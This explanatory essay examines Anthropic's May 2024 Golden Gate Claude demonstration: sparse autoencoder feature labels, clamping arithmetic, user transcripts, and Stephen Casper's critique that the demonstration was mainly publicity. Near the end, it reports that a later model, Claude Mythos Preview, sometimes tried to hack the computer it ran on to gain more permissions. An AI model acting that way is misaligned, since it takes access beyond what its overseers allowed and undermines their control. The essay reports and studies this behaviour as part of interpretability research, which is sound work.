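# Golden Gate Claude and public steering demonstrations as outside checks on feature labels

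## What Anthropic released in May 2024 and what a feature label claims

Golden Gate Claude was a version of the large language model Claude 3 Sonnet that the AI company Anthropic offered to the public on its chat site, claude.ai, for 24 hours in May 2024. Anthropic's researchers had increased the strength of one component inside the model that they associate with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, and the altered model brought the bridge into its answers on almost any subject.

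The demonstration grew out of interpretability research, which studies the numbers inside a neural network to work out how the network produces its output. Researchers look for recurring patterns in those numbers, called features, and give each one a short description, called a feature label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". Claude 3 Sonnet is a closed model, so people outside Anthropic can see its replies but not its weights (the numbers that training fixes) or its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a particular text). For one day, the public could talk to a model that Anthropic had altered through a labelled feature, but they could not see the measurements behind the label. How much they could learn about the label depends on exactly what Anthropic did and what the label is supposed to mean.

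### The release

Before the public demonstration, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), published on Tuesday 21 May 2024, reported the extraction of millions of features from the version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic was then serving to customers. In a plain-language summary of the paper, Anthropic used the Golden Gate Bridge feature as its main example of what happens when researchers amplify a feature. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally answers that it is an AI and has none, but with the feature amplified, it answered that it was the bridge. Anthropic added that users could not manipulate its models in this way.

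Two days later, Anthropic let users talk to the result of one such manipulation. *Golden Gate Claude* (Anthropic, 2024), an announcement dated 23 May, invited everyone to try the model by clicking a bridge logo on claude.ai. It called the model a research demonstration only and warned that it might behave in unexpected and even jarring ways. A similar warning beneath the model's replies described it as "an experimental model demonstrating a technique from our recent interpretability research" and added, "Don't expect 'reasonable' responses from this model." The software developer and blogger Willison (2024) copied this warning along with a recipe he had asked for, and it appears after nearly every answer in *golden gate claude, round 1* (riceissa, 2024), a transcript that a user posted on 24 May. About 24 hours after the release, Willison added to his post that the model seemed to be gone.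 Anthropic later confirmed at the top of its announcement that the demonstration had run for 24 hours.

Anthropic said it had made a "precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it runs. Researchers call this method feature steering. Anthropic said explicitly that it had not asked the model to play a part, added a system prompt (text that an operator attaches to every input, such as an instruction to pretend to be a bridge), or fine-tuned the model by training it further on new data. Role-play and system prompts work through the text the model receives, and fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The method Anthropic described changes the activations while leaving the text and weights as they were.

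Users got this method at a single setting. They could not adjust the steering strength to see how mentions of the bridge changed with it, and they could not choose another feature or see any activation values. Anthropic's announcement did not give the steering strength or the feature's catalogue number, and it referred readers to the paper for details. Users could compare the steered model with ordinary Claude 3 Sonnet, which was available on the same site, by asking both the same question.

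Readers of the paper had somewhat more information. For many features, Anthropic had published pages of texts on which the feature is active. A reader commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* (2024), a blog post about the research, pointed out that the online catalogue also displayed 1,000 randomly selected features from each training run. But Anthropic had computed all of these pages in advance, so outsiders could not run a new sentence through the model and see the feature's value.

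### From the residual stream to a feature

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Claude and nearly all of its competitors are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. The running total is called the residual stream. Halfway up the stack, a token's vector holds the sum of everything the earlier layers have contributed, and the later layers use it to predict the next token.

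Templeton and colleagues took their measurements at that halfway point. They chose the residual stream partly because it is smaller than the other places they might have looked, so it takes less computation to work with. They also expected the middle of the model to hold abstract concepts, and they suspected that the model spreads some concepts over several layers. The residual stream is a running sum, so it at least includes the parts of those concepts that earlier layers have written.

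A researcher learns almost nothing by reading the vector one number at a time. Anthropic explained in its summary that each concept is spread across many of the model's neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. A space with D dimensions has room for only D directions at exact right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles, and a network can use these to represent more concepts than it has dimensions. If this is right, the meaningful units are directions, which researchers have to find.

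Templeton and colleagues searched for them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network trained to rewrite the vector as a sum of a few directions out of a very large set. It has two steps. The encoder computes a strength for each feature:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

Here x is the residual stream vector at one token, eᵢ is a list of weights that the SAE has learned for feature number i, and aᵢ is a single learned number that works as a threshold. The product eᵢ · x measures how far x points along eᵢ. ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some positive degree. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from those strengths:

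x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_F(x)d_F

Each dᵢ is the direction belonging to feature i, F is the number of features, b is a constant vector, and x̂ is the rebuilt copy of x. (The directions here have length one, with the encoder scaled to match. The paper does the same scaling in a separate step.) Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make the following quantity small, on average over a great deal of text:

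‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_F(x))

The squared distance penalises inaccurate copies, and the sum penalises feature activity, so the SAE keeps most features at zero and uses only a handful for each token. The constant λ sets the balance between the two penalties, and Templeton and colleagues set it to 5. This procedure doesn't refer to bridges or any other named concept. It produces numbered directions, which are labelled afterwards.

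Anthropic trained three sparse autoencoders (SAEs), called 1M, 4M and 34M, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. In all three, fewer than 300 features on average were active on a given token, and the reconstructed vector explained at least 65% of the variance in the original. Over a sample of ten million tokens, about 2% of the features in 1M, 35% in 4M and 65% in 34M never activated, leaving 34M with roughly 12 million working features.

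The bridge feature is 34M/31164353, meaning number 31,164,353 in the 34M SAE, the largest one. The features a researcher finds, and how narrow their labels can be, depend in part on the number of features in the SAE. A single "San Francisco" feature in the 1M SAE corresponds to two features in the 4M SAE and to eleven narrower ones in the 34M SAE. The 1M SAE also has a feature for famous tourist attractions that is active on the Golden Gate Bridge, the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel.

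### How researchers write a label

Researchers look for what a numbered direction might stand for by running a large body of text through the model and the SAE and noting where the feature is strongest. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes how this is done with 100 million tokens of text. For every feature, the software keeps the tokens with the highest activations, plus ten times as many picked at random from all the tokens on which the feature is active. It then computes the feature's strength on the neighbouring tokens, so that a person can read each passage with the active words highlighted.

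The passages at the top of the ranking are the feature's top-activating examples, and a label is usually a summary of what they have in common. For 34M/31164353, Templeton and colleagues print five examples drawn from the top 20. These mention, among other things, a park beside the bridge, a drive to reach it before sunset and the guard kept on it. All five contain the words "the Golden Gate Bridge", and the label is based on that. Sometimes a model writes the summary, as in the paper's appendix, where Claude wrote most of the descriptions for a long list of safety-related features.

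Labeling a feature from the passages that activate it most strongly is an inference. Five passages that all name the bridge would fit the label "Golden Gate Bridge", but they would also fit "landmarks of San Francisco", "famous suspension bridges" or "the English words Golden Gate". Choosing among these labels requires other texts, including some that activate the feature weakly or not at all. "Scaling Monosemanticity" reports that weaker activations include other tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments, so the label describes the feature at its strongest.

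The paper's methods appendix gives two cautions about the examples. First, their texts came from two public collections, The Pile and Common Crawl, and included none of the human-and-assistant dialogue on which Anthropic fine-tunes Claude, although the public encountered the feature only in dialogue. Second, such examples show only correlation. A feature might activate reliably in the presence of something and still have no effect on the model's output. Templeton and colleagues used steering partly to rule that out.

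### Clamping as arithmetic

They steered by clamping, that is, by fixing a feature at a chosen value whatever the input. For a single feature the operation comes to one line:

x′ = x + (c − f(x))d

Here x and x′ are the residual stream vectors before and after the change, f(x) is the feature's strength before the change, c is the value the researchers set it to, and d is the feature's direction.

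The formula follows from the paper's appendix, which describes the procedure in words. Templeton and colleagues split x into the SAE's rebuilt copy and the error, which is whatever the copy misses. Inside the copy, they replace the feature's strength f(x) with c. Every other term of the sum stays the same, so the copy changes by exactly (c − f(x))d. They then add the error back unchanged to get x′. They keep the error because the copy may miss as much as a third of the variance, and a model running on the copy alone would differ from ordinary Claude in ways unrelated to the bridge. The later layers then run on x′. The researchers apply the change to every input at every token position.

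The paper states c as a multiple of the feature's maximum, the highest value recorded for it on the SAE's training text. In the bridge example, c is 10 times the maximum, and at that setting Claude identified itself as the bridge. If m is the maximum, the change adds 10m of the direction d on a token that has nothing to do with bridges, where f(x) is zero, and 9m on a token where the feature is already at its maximum. The change is therefore nearly the same on every token. The effect of strong clamping thus depends almost entirely on d and very little on the encoder, the half of the SAE that determines when the feature is active and hence which examples a labeller reads.

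Ten times the maximum is at the edge of the range that "Scaling Monosemanticity" typically uses, which runs from −10 to 10. A negative value pushes the model the opposite way along d. Extremes such as 100 in either direction tend to reduce the model to nonsense, such as repeating the same token. A feature for transit infrastructure got Claude to mention a bridge at only 5 times its maximum, and one for errors in computer code produced an imaginary error message at only 3 times. Even these values are higher than the features reach in ordinary text. The paper suggests that such high values may be needed because the experiments change one feature alone, whereas several related features would normally rise together.

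The value of c for the model on claude.ai is unknown. One answer weakly suggests that it was lower than in the paper's example, which used 10 times the maximum. When riceissa asked the model who it was, it said it was Claude, an AI with a particular fascination for the bridge, while the model in the paper's example claimed to be the bridge. This is only one answer, and the two questions differed.

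### Four claims in one label

The statement "this is the Golden Gate Bridge feature" contains four claims when applied to the model Anthropic released in May 2024, and any of them could be false while others are true.

Specificity is how reliably the bridge is present in the text when the feature is active. A feature that activated for any tall orange structure would have low specificity, even if it also activated every time the bridge appeared. Templeton and colleagues used another model, Claude 3 Opus, to score specificity, and the feature's strong activations scored well.

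Sensitivity is how reliably the feature is active when the bridge is present. A feature that came on only where tourists describe the view of the bridge could be perfectly specific and still miss every engineering report on the bridge's cables. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that sensitivity was more difficult to measure, because it is hard to generate text about a concept without bias. As a basic check, Anthropic ran the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge through the model in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in each case. That counts against the feature tracking a particular English phrase, but the check used only a handful of sentences, all of them definitions of the bridge.

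Influence is the claim that changing the feature changes the output in the way the label suggests. Specificity and sensitivity do not guarantee influence, since later layers might not use a direction that tracks the bridge perfectly. Clamping tests influence directly. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) describes the bridge experiment and others like it as qualitative experiments that the company ran to verify its interpretations of features by checking whether outputs changed in intuitive ways.

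Provenance is a claim about the demonstration, and the paper had no need to discuss it because the researchers had made the change themselves. Visitors to claude.ai had to take Anthropic's word that the model behind the bridge logo differed from ordinary Claude 3 Sonnet only by the change the company described. If Anthropic had instead used a system prompt telling Claude to bring up the bridge at every opportunity, the replies would still have been full of the bridge, but users would have learned nothing from them about what clamping feature 34M/31164353 does.

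Members of the public could not check all four claims equally well. Specificity and sensitivity describe activation values on given texts, and users saw no activation values. Influence describes outputs, and users saw many of those, but a reply about the bridge is evidence of the feature's influence only if that feature is what Anthropic changed. A user's evidence for influence therefore depends on the claim about provenance.

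A conversation is evidence for one of these claims over a rival hypothesis to the extent that it is more probable if the claim is true than if the rival is. The ratio of the two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio. The pretzel recipe that Willison received, which calls for a box of baked bricks from the Golden Gate Bridge, is far more probable from an altered Claude than from the ordinary one, so it is strong evidence of some alteration. But the recipe does not help to choose between two kinds of alteration that would each produce it about equally often, because the ratio is then close to 1.

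## The case that the demonstration was evidence

Anthropic was already using steering to test its feature labels in the paper it published two days before the public demonstration. Templeton and colleagues relied on steering for their claims about the features' influence, and they considered the results "compelling evidence" that Claude uses its features in the way the labels suggest. When Anthropic announced the demonstration, it wrote more broadly that finding and altering these features made it more confident that it was beginning to understand how large language models work.

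### A prediction that could have failed

The paper makes its argument in a single sentence about the bridge feature and the transit feature. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

- The researchers wrote the label only from texts in which the feature is active.
- They then forced the feature on in conversations where it is normally inactive.
- Claude's answers turned to the Golden Gate Bridge.
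- If the label had been wrong, the answers would probably have turned to some other subject, or to none.

Templeton and colleagues state the first three claims and leave the reader to infer the fourth. If all four are true, the label passed a test it could have failed, so anyone who doubted it should doubt it less.

The argument depends on testing the label with evidence that was not used to create it. A summary of five passages about the bridge will fit those passages, so rereading them does not test it. Clamping the feature during a conversation about something else produces a different kind of evidence, because it shows how the feature affects what Claude writes, while the label was based on what Claude reads. Nothing in the earlier steps guaranteed that this effect would match the label, since the SAE's training took no account of what Claude's later layers do with any of its directions.

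Another experiment in the paper shows how precise such a prediction can be. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that is active on the names of computer functions that add numbers, including functions that only call another function that adds, and labelled it as representing addition. They then clamped it to 5 times its maximum while Claude read a function that multiplies 1 by 2. Claude gave the output as 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. Anyone who trusted the label could have predicted the 3, whereas the bridge label only lets a reader predict that the bridge will come up somehow.

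The paper doesn't test whether a wrong label would have failed, but later experiments on open models, whose weights anyone can download, suggest that labels often do fail. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, describe a feature in a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, that they labeled "AI self-disclaimer" based on its top-activating examples. Given that label, strengthening the feature should produce more disclaimers. Without steering, the model gave a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. At the highest steering strength they used, it gave none. At half that strength, it answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also cite earlier work by Huang and colleagues, who found that even high-confidence explanations of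 individual neurons had little causal efficacy.

A feature can also fail a steering test even when its label describes its inputs well. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature two scores, both based on the words that the feature's direction would most directly promote in the output. The input score measures how well those words match the texts that activate the feature, and the output score measures how well they match the feature's effect on what the model writes. Features with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the intended subject. So even if "Golden Gate Bridge" perfectly described the texts that activate Anthropic's feature, clamping it might not have made Claude talk about the bridge.

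In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) give the most direct recent defence of steering as a test of feature labels. They labelled features in the open model Gemma 2 by matching each feature's activity to the tags that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange gave their posts. Then they clamped each feature and had GPT-4o rate whether the steered text included the tagged subject. They call steering a causal experiment and argue that success would confirm what one might consider a feature's "ground truth" label. They report that their features were "surprisingly causal of their identified labels", even when they chose features without measuring how well those features steer.

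Jørgensen and Hansen add that steering is useful because a feature can seem to mean different things in different collections of texts. This applies to the bridge label, because Anthropic took its examples from web text and similar sources but tested the feature in dialogue. But a steering test is easier to pass when researchers can choose the strength. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths and picked the best one for each feature using some of the responses, then used the rest for scoring. Anthropic could also choose its strength, and it didn't report in the paper how many settings it tried before showing the bridge example at 10 times the maximum.

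Steering gives strong evidence against labels that are far off but only weak evidence against labels that are nearly right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that strongly clamping a correctly labelled bridge feature has a 20% chance of making a model dwell on the bridge, and that clamping a feature for something unrelated, such as tax law, has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The likelihood ratio is then 0.2 ÷ 0.0001, or 2,000, which is enough to overcome a great deal of doubt. But if the true label is "landmarks of San Francisco", clamping the feature might easily have a 10% chance of making the model dwell on the city's most famous landmark, and the ratio drops to 2.

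### What the public release added

The paper's discussion of steering with the bridge feature rests on a single example, in which the researchers asked Claude about its physical form. A sceptical reader could suspect that they had tried many questions and printed the one that worked best. The announcement gave three more examples. If asked how to spend $10, the altered model would recommend paying the toll to drive across the bridge. If asked for a love story, it would write about a car that can't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. If asked what it imagined it looked like, it would probably describe the bridge. Anthropic also predicted that replies to most queries would mention the bridge, even when it wasn't directly relevant.

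After that, people outside Anthropic chose the questions. Some of them tried to make the model stop talking about the bridge, which the researchers had less reason to try. If the effect had depended on a few well-chosen prompts, users would have found out quickly.

The release was less likely to prove the label itself wrong, because Anthropic had already seen what clamping the feature did and was unlikely to put a model on its website that talked about something else. The public could add information about how widely the effect held.

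### What users saw

Willison asked Golden Gate Claude for names for a pet pelican. The first suggestion was "Golden Gate", described as a good fit for the bird's striking orange colour and beautiful suspension cables. His other request was for chocolate-covered pretzels. The answer was laid out like an ordinary recipe, with quantities and seven numbered steps, but pretzels appeared in neither the ingredients nor the steps. In the recipe, fog rolls in while the salt water heats, and the cook lays a length of the bridge out flat, crosses above it by hot air balloon or helicopter, and pours on the chocolate. The bridge then stays open to pedestrians.

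riceissa tried to talk the model out of it. Asked why it was obsessed with the bridge, the model replied that it had no particular obsession or fixation. Asked why it kept mentioning the bridge, it denied doing so, and said that its first response had only described views of "the iconic bridge". That response had in fact opened by welcoming the user to the Golden Gate Bridge.

riceissa then proposed a game in which the model couldn't mention San Francisco or the bridge for ten responses. It lost three times. In the first round it got through a question about how it was doing without using either name, but it talked about low-hanging fog and the winds of "the bay area", and it named San Francisco in its next answer. In the second, it offered the colour orange and the fog as hints that it was nowhere near San Francisco. In the third, asked where it was, it described the Golden Gate Bridge rising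 to the west. After that it gave up and said it might as well embrace the subject.

The game is more informative than another recipe because the user was working against the steering. It also shows that clamping did more than insert a fixed phrase, since the model still wrote about fog and the bay when it managed to avoid the forbidden names. That fits a feature for the bridge and its surroundings, though it would fit a feature for San Francisco about as well.

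Other users had a less consistent experience. In a group of programmers who tried the model together in a chat channel, one missed the bridge logo and began by talking to ordinary Claude by mistake. When that person switched to the right model, its first reply didn't mention the bridge but badly misunderstood an offer to pass on a message. On the second attempt, it misunderstood the offer in the same way, then quickly changed the subject to the bridge. On the third, it talked a little longer about Josh, the man under discussion, before going on about the bridge. A user quoted by Mowshowitz complained that the model misread questions as well as drifting towards its topic, and wished Anthropic had provided a slider for the strength.

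Fiora Starlight, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, later recalled that the model would often try to talk about other things and sometimes briefly succeed, but that in other conversations it seemed thrilled to think about nothing but the bridge. There is no transcript to support this recollection, but it fits both riceissa's game and the programmers' first reply.

*Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024), a blog post from the UCSF NeuroAI Lab, attempted to analyze Golden Gate Claude's conversations. It took some of the author's own exchanges and some found on the social network X, presented them to Claude 3 Opus as an interview between a neurologist and a patient with dementia, and asked for a diagnosis. Claude 3 Opus listed perseveration (returning to the same subject after the conversation has moved on) and confabulation, along with preserved grammar and fluency. This description matches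 the other transcripts, but it is weak evidence as an independent assessment because the author picked the examples and told Claude 3 Opus in advance that the patient had dementia.

These records are few, and nobody gathered them systematically. The people who kept them mostly found them funny. Willison introduced his as "absurdly fun and weird", and a dull answer would have been much less likely to end up on a blog. Nobody counted the conversations in which the model didn't mention the bridge, either. Readers therefore can't tell from these records how often it did, or whether Anthropic was right that most replies would. Willison and riceissa also posted no answers from ordinary Claude to the same questions.

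Even a small and biased sample is enough to support the simpler claim that the alteration made Claude bring up the bridge on unrelated subjects, because ordinary Claude almost never does this. The sample does not establish that clamping this feature was the cause, since a hidden instruction could have produced many of the same replies.

### Mowshowitz's and Pressman's defences

In *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, Mowshowitz accepts specificity and influence together as a test of a label. If a feature reliably goes with a concept and also affects behaviour, he writes, you can be confident that you know roughly what it is doing. He describes the public model as fun but also "good verification that the features are roughly what we think they are."

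"Roughly" and "in the ballpark" accurately describe how precise this evidence is. Steering gives strong evidence that the feature isn't about tax law, but only weak evidence that it represents the bridge rather than the rest of San Francisco, and Mowshowitz claims no more precision than that. He also worried about how Anthropic had selected its examples. He thought the researcher Stephen Casper, who accused the company of cherry-picking, had offered a useful corrective but held the paper to an unreasonable standard.

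John David Pressman, whose comments Mowshowitz quotes and strongly endorses, was answering a different complaint, that the research was "just steering vectors with extra steps". A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its output. They can build one without an SAE. For the bridge, they might collect texts about it and texts about other things, then find the direction that best separates the model's activations on the two sets. Adding that direction could also produce a model that keeps talking about the bridge.

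Pressman agrees that this is fine for controlling a model. He objects that it teaches researchers little about how the model itself categorizes things, because they decided in advance to look for the bridge and got back a direction that fits their own categories. Anthropic's SAE was given no list of concepts to find, and one of its directions was still associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. Pressman thinks unsupervised extraction of this kind raises our confidence that models learn humanlike concepts, and that part of its value is connecting the extracted concepts to the model's outputs. Steering makes that connection. Without it, the direction might be a pattern that the SAE found but Claude never used.

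This is a good argument for the paper, though the SAE's size affects which concepts it finds, as the splitting of the San Francisco feature showed. So the direction for the bridge reflects something in Claude, but the boundaries between concepts depend partly on the size the researchers chose.

Pressman's argument is weaker as a defence of the public demonstration. The advantage he describes lies in how Anthropic found the direction, which users can't learn from a conversation on claude.ai. A model steered with a hand-built vector might have written the same pretzel recipe. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whom Mowshowitz also quotes, thought the two sides were partly talking past each other. He agreed that the point of the work was to understand SAEs and show that they scale. But he thought much of the excitement came from people who had never seen steering before and were amazed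 that anyone could make a model obsessed with a bridge. Nanda believed this was the largest model he had seen steered, but still called the result a difference in degree.

### What users could check

Someone using claude.ai during the demonstration could check directly that the answers turned to the bridge. They could ask their own questions, repeat them, and ask ordinary Claude the same ones.

Anthropic published the label on the Tuesday, before the public conversations, along with texts on which the feature is active. Outsiders could therefore check that the label came first and that it fit the texts, but not whether the researchers had looked at any steered output before settling on it.

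The site displayed only Claude's text, not its activations, so users had to trust Anthropic's claims that it had forced this particular feature on and that the feature would otherwise have been inactive while Claude discussed pretzels or pelicans.

Users would have needed to steer many other features and compare the results with each feature's label to find out how often a wrong label fails a steering test. Anthropic gave them one feature at one strength, so in May 2024 they could only judge whether the premise sounded plausible. The relevant experiments on Gemma and Qwen came one and two years later.

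## The case that it was mainly publicity

Stephen Casper, an AI researcher at MIT, predicted this kind of experiment before Anthropic published its paper. On 5 May 2024 he posted ten predictions about the company's next paper on sparse autoencoders, each with a probability. He gave 95% to "streetlight edits", in which researchers pick some features that look interpretable and turn them up or down to see whether the model behaves as expected. The name comes from an old joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Golden Gate Claude was an edit of this kind, made available for the public to talk to.

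Casper reviewed the paper on 21 May, the day it came out, in *EIS XIII* (scasper, 2024), a post on LessWrong. He praised its experiments but thought it fell short of his expectations. He was also beginning to worry that "safety washing" might explain Anthropic's recent interpretability research better than practical safety work. Safety washing, like greenwashing, means presenting work as a contribution to safety when it mostly benefits the company's reputation.

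Casper's post came out two days before the public release, so it isn't a review of Golden Gate Claude. His complaints about hand-picked features and missing comparisons also apply to the release, but his score for the paper doesn't. His complaint about cherry-picked examples applies only in part, because the public chose its own questions.

### Ten predictions and a score of −0.74

For each prediction with probability p, Casper gave the paper 1 − p points if it did what he predicted and −p points if it didn't.

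| Prediction | Probability | Done? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People look at the texts that activate features and judge whether they seem coherent | 99% | Yes | +0.01 |
| Streetlight edits | 95% | Yes | +0.05 |
| A cherry-picked proof of concept for a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | +0.20 |
| Fine-tuning through the SAE that beats standard methods | 20% | No | −0.20 |
| Showing that a model running through its SAE does badly on unfamiliar inputs, which might disable hidden harmful abilities | 20% | No | −0.20 |
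| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that appears in the SAE's training data | 25% | No | −0.25 |
| Finding and fixing a new fault that does not appear in that data | 5% | No | −0.05 |
| Using the SAE to detect anomalies such as jailbreaks | 15% | No | −0.15 |
| Adversarial training on the SAE's features | 10% | No | −0.10 |
| Arbitrary edits, chosen without first looking for convenient features | 5% | No | −0.05 |

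The three successes add 0.26 points and the seven misses subtract 1.00, for a total of −0.74. This equals the number of things the paper did, 3, minus the sum of the probabilities, 3.74. The paper therefore did about 0.74 fewer things than Casper expected on average.

The shortfall is small. If the ten events are independent, Casper's own probabilities give about a 25% chance of exactly this result, and no other result was more likely. The score also depends on how optimistic the forecaster was. Someone who had given each of the last seven items a 1% chance would have scored the same paper at +0.19. A commenter, sanxiyn, made a similar point using share prices, which can fall when a profitable company earns less than investors expected.

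The total in the table is less damaging to Anthropic's paper than which three items it completed. Casper noted that researchers had already done things like these before the paper. It did none of the other seven, which would have gone further towards showing that SAEs are useful, especially where he required them to beat existing tools.

### No practical task and no baseline

Zack Davis, another commenter, asked why the paper's steering examples didn't count as a practical task. Casper replied that they were good experiments, which was why he had credited the paper with the third prediction, but he had two objections. First, the researchers had found features and then shown what those features could do. He would have preferred them to start with a fixed list of edits, such as one from earlier work on model editing, then try to make them with the SAE. Second, they had not compared the SAE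 with another method of making the same changes, such as fine-tuning or ordinary steering vectors. Casper admitted that a fair comparison would be difficult, because an SAE takes a lot of computation to train before it can be used for editing.

Aaron Scher suggested a simple test of this kind in the same thread. The paper described clamping features for sycophancy, or excessive flattery, so the researchers could have checked whether this changed the model's score on an existing sycophancy benchmark.

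Both objections apply to Golden Gate Claude. A model that brings up the bridge in a recipe has no practical use, so there was no useful task on which to judge it. Visitors to claude.ai could compare it with ordinary Claude, but not with a Claude that Anthropic had altered in some other way.

Mowshowitz called this standard unreasonable. In his view, Casper was asking whether the technique beats the alternatives in practice, while Anthropic was asking whether it works and what it can do. He thought the sixth item, fixing a known harmful behaviour, came closest to something the paper should have included, but that researchers have to publish at some point.

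Chris Leong defended Anthropic's priorities on other grounds. He argued that it was important to learn whether the method works on larger models, and that independent researchers could run some of the other experiments but not that one. This is a good reason for Anthropic to have focused on scale, but it doesn't excuse the missing baselines on Claude, which only Anthropic could have run because they also require access to the model's activations. Leong softened his criticism after reading the summary at the top of Casper's post, and said he would be more inclined to agree with Casper if Anthropic made no significant progress on testing the method's robustness within a year.

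Casper discussed the public demonstration directly in a later post. He called it an impressive feat of streetlight model editing, though he wished Anthropic had tried to demonstrate unlearning (removing knowledge or an ability from a model) instead. He also ranked interpretability research in five tiers:

1. Pontification, where researchers assert an interpretation without testing it.
2. Basic science, where they use an interpretation to make a prediction and confirm it.
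3. Streetlight or toy demonstrations of a useful type of task.
4. Useful engineering, where the method does a real job better than the alternatives.
5. A net benefit to safety.

Casper placed Golden Gate Claude in the third tier, along with several other recent results. The tiers rank research by how close it comes to being useful. Testing whether a feature label is right belongs in the second tier, and a demonstration can pass that test without having any practical use. His objection is therefore compatible with the bridge label being correct.

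### Whether anyone has achieved the rest since

Mowshowitz expected most of the missing items to happen within a year, and he set up a prediction market on a stricter version of that claim. Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* would resolve as "Yes" if researchers publicly achieved at least eight of the ten by 26 May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. Three had already happened, so a "Yes" required five of the other seven. Mowshowitz wrote that he presumed this had not happened, gave traders a short time to argue otherwise, and resolved the market as "No" on 2 June. The resolution isn't an item-by-item audit, and researchers may have achieved as many as four of the seven.

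Other results from that year support Casper's doubts about competitiveness. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni et al. (2025) tested SAEs on probing, or training a simple classifier to detect something from a model's activations. SAEs sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of baseline methods did not consistently improve on the baselines alone. SAEs also looked promising at first for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but simpler methods gave similar results. Much like Casper, Kantamneni et al. argued that if SAEs really advance our understanding of neural networks, they should improve performance on a real task that is hard to fake, and they found relatively few cases where SAEs had done so.

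Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on SAEs. In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of that year, when the team tried to improve its metrics without asking whether the technique was useful.

It is less clear whether these failures reflect problems with the features themselves. Some had taken DeepMind's negative results on probing as evidence about whether SAEs represent concepts crisply, but Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputed that probing experiments test this. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs may be less effective for acting on concepts people already have in mind but are powerful for discovering ones they don't. If that is right, most of Casper's list tests SAEs on their weaker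 use. Golden Gate Claude did too, because it showed the public Anthropic acting on one familiar concept, whatever the company had discovered with its SAE.

By 2026 SAEs had some practical uses. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, an overview of interpretability methods, reports that they generally failed to outperform simpler methods at jobs such as lie detection. But it also describes Anthropic using one to investigate a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, which sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on to gain more permissions. Anthropic found that features for security risks and unsafe code were active in these cases. When it suppressed them, the model became more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to recognise actions it should avoid. This investigation is much closer than Golden Gate Claude to the diagnostic work Casper wanted, although it doesn't show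 that SAEs are better than the alternatives.

### How new the steering was

Nanda thought Anthropic's steering differed from earlier work only in degree, and he had done some of that earlier work himself. In a research update from Google DeepMind, he and Arthur Conmy trained SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 XL, a much older and smaller open model, and found a single feature for anger. Other researchers had already built a steering vector for anger without an SAE. Conmy and Nanda reported that their feature did better than this vector in some respects and worse in none.

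Researchers had already steered a language model with one labelled SAE feature and compared the result with an existing method. Anthropic added a far larger model, millions of features to choose from, and some more abstract examples, such as the feature for errors in code. The public release also let people without technical skill see the effect for themselves.

The release's lack of novelty makes it less important as a scientific advance, but doesn't weaken its evidence about the bridge label. Earlier work that steered GPT-2 XL with an anger feature doesn't show what feature 34M/31164353 does in Claude. Someone who knew that work would have learned less from the release about steering in general.

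### How Anthropic presented the work

Casper thought the paper's headline claims were broader than its results. One example was "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", which could mean either that such features exist or that SAEs produce them reliably. He also complained that the paper left out earlier research on how interpretability methods can mislead, that Anthropic doesn't put its interpretability papers through peer review, and that the company and its employees promote each new one with enthusiastic posts.

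Casper argued that this had consequences outside the field. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had told the British parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, the difficulty of seeing why an AI model gives the answers it does. Cody Rushing blamed the firm, since Anthropic's researchers had been clear that much remained to be done. Nanda agreed and accused the firm of lying to governments. Another commenter, roha, added that two people connected with a similar letter to President Biden had since admitted that the claim was false. Casper accepted the criticism as basically fair, but he still thought claims like Anthropic's contributed to the misconception.

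The firm's statement can't be a result of the May 2024 research, because Casper cited it on the day the paper came out. His other example, a viral post claiming that researchers had solved interpretability's hard problem, dates from October 2023. Both exaggerated Anthropic's earlier work, which gives some reason to expect that people would exaggerate a popular demonstration too, but they are not evidence that Golden Gate Claude misled any policymaker.

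Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who shared some of Casper's concerns, worried less about false claims than about general enthusiasm. He found the work useful but thought that people systematically overrated Anthropic's interpretability papers and that the team could do something about it. He considered such overrating especially bad in a field that aims to detect subtle and dangerous failures. Leong and a commenter called Jai saw some value in publicity. Leong thought eye-catching results build excitement for the field, and Jai thought hype attracts the critics who find a project's flaws.

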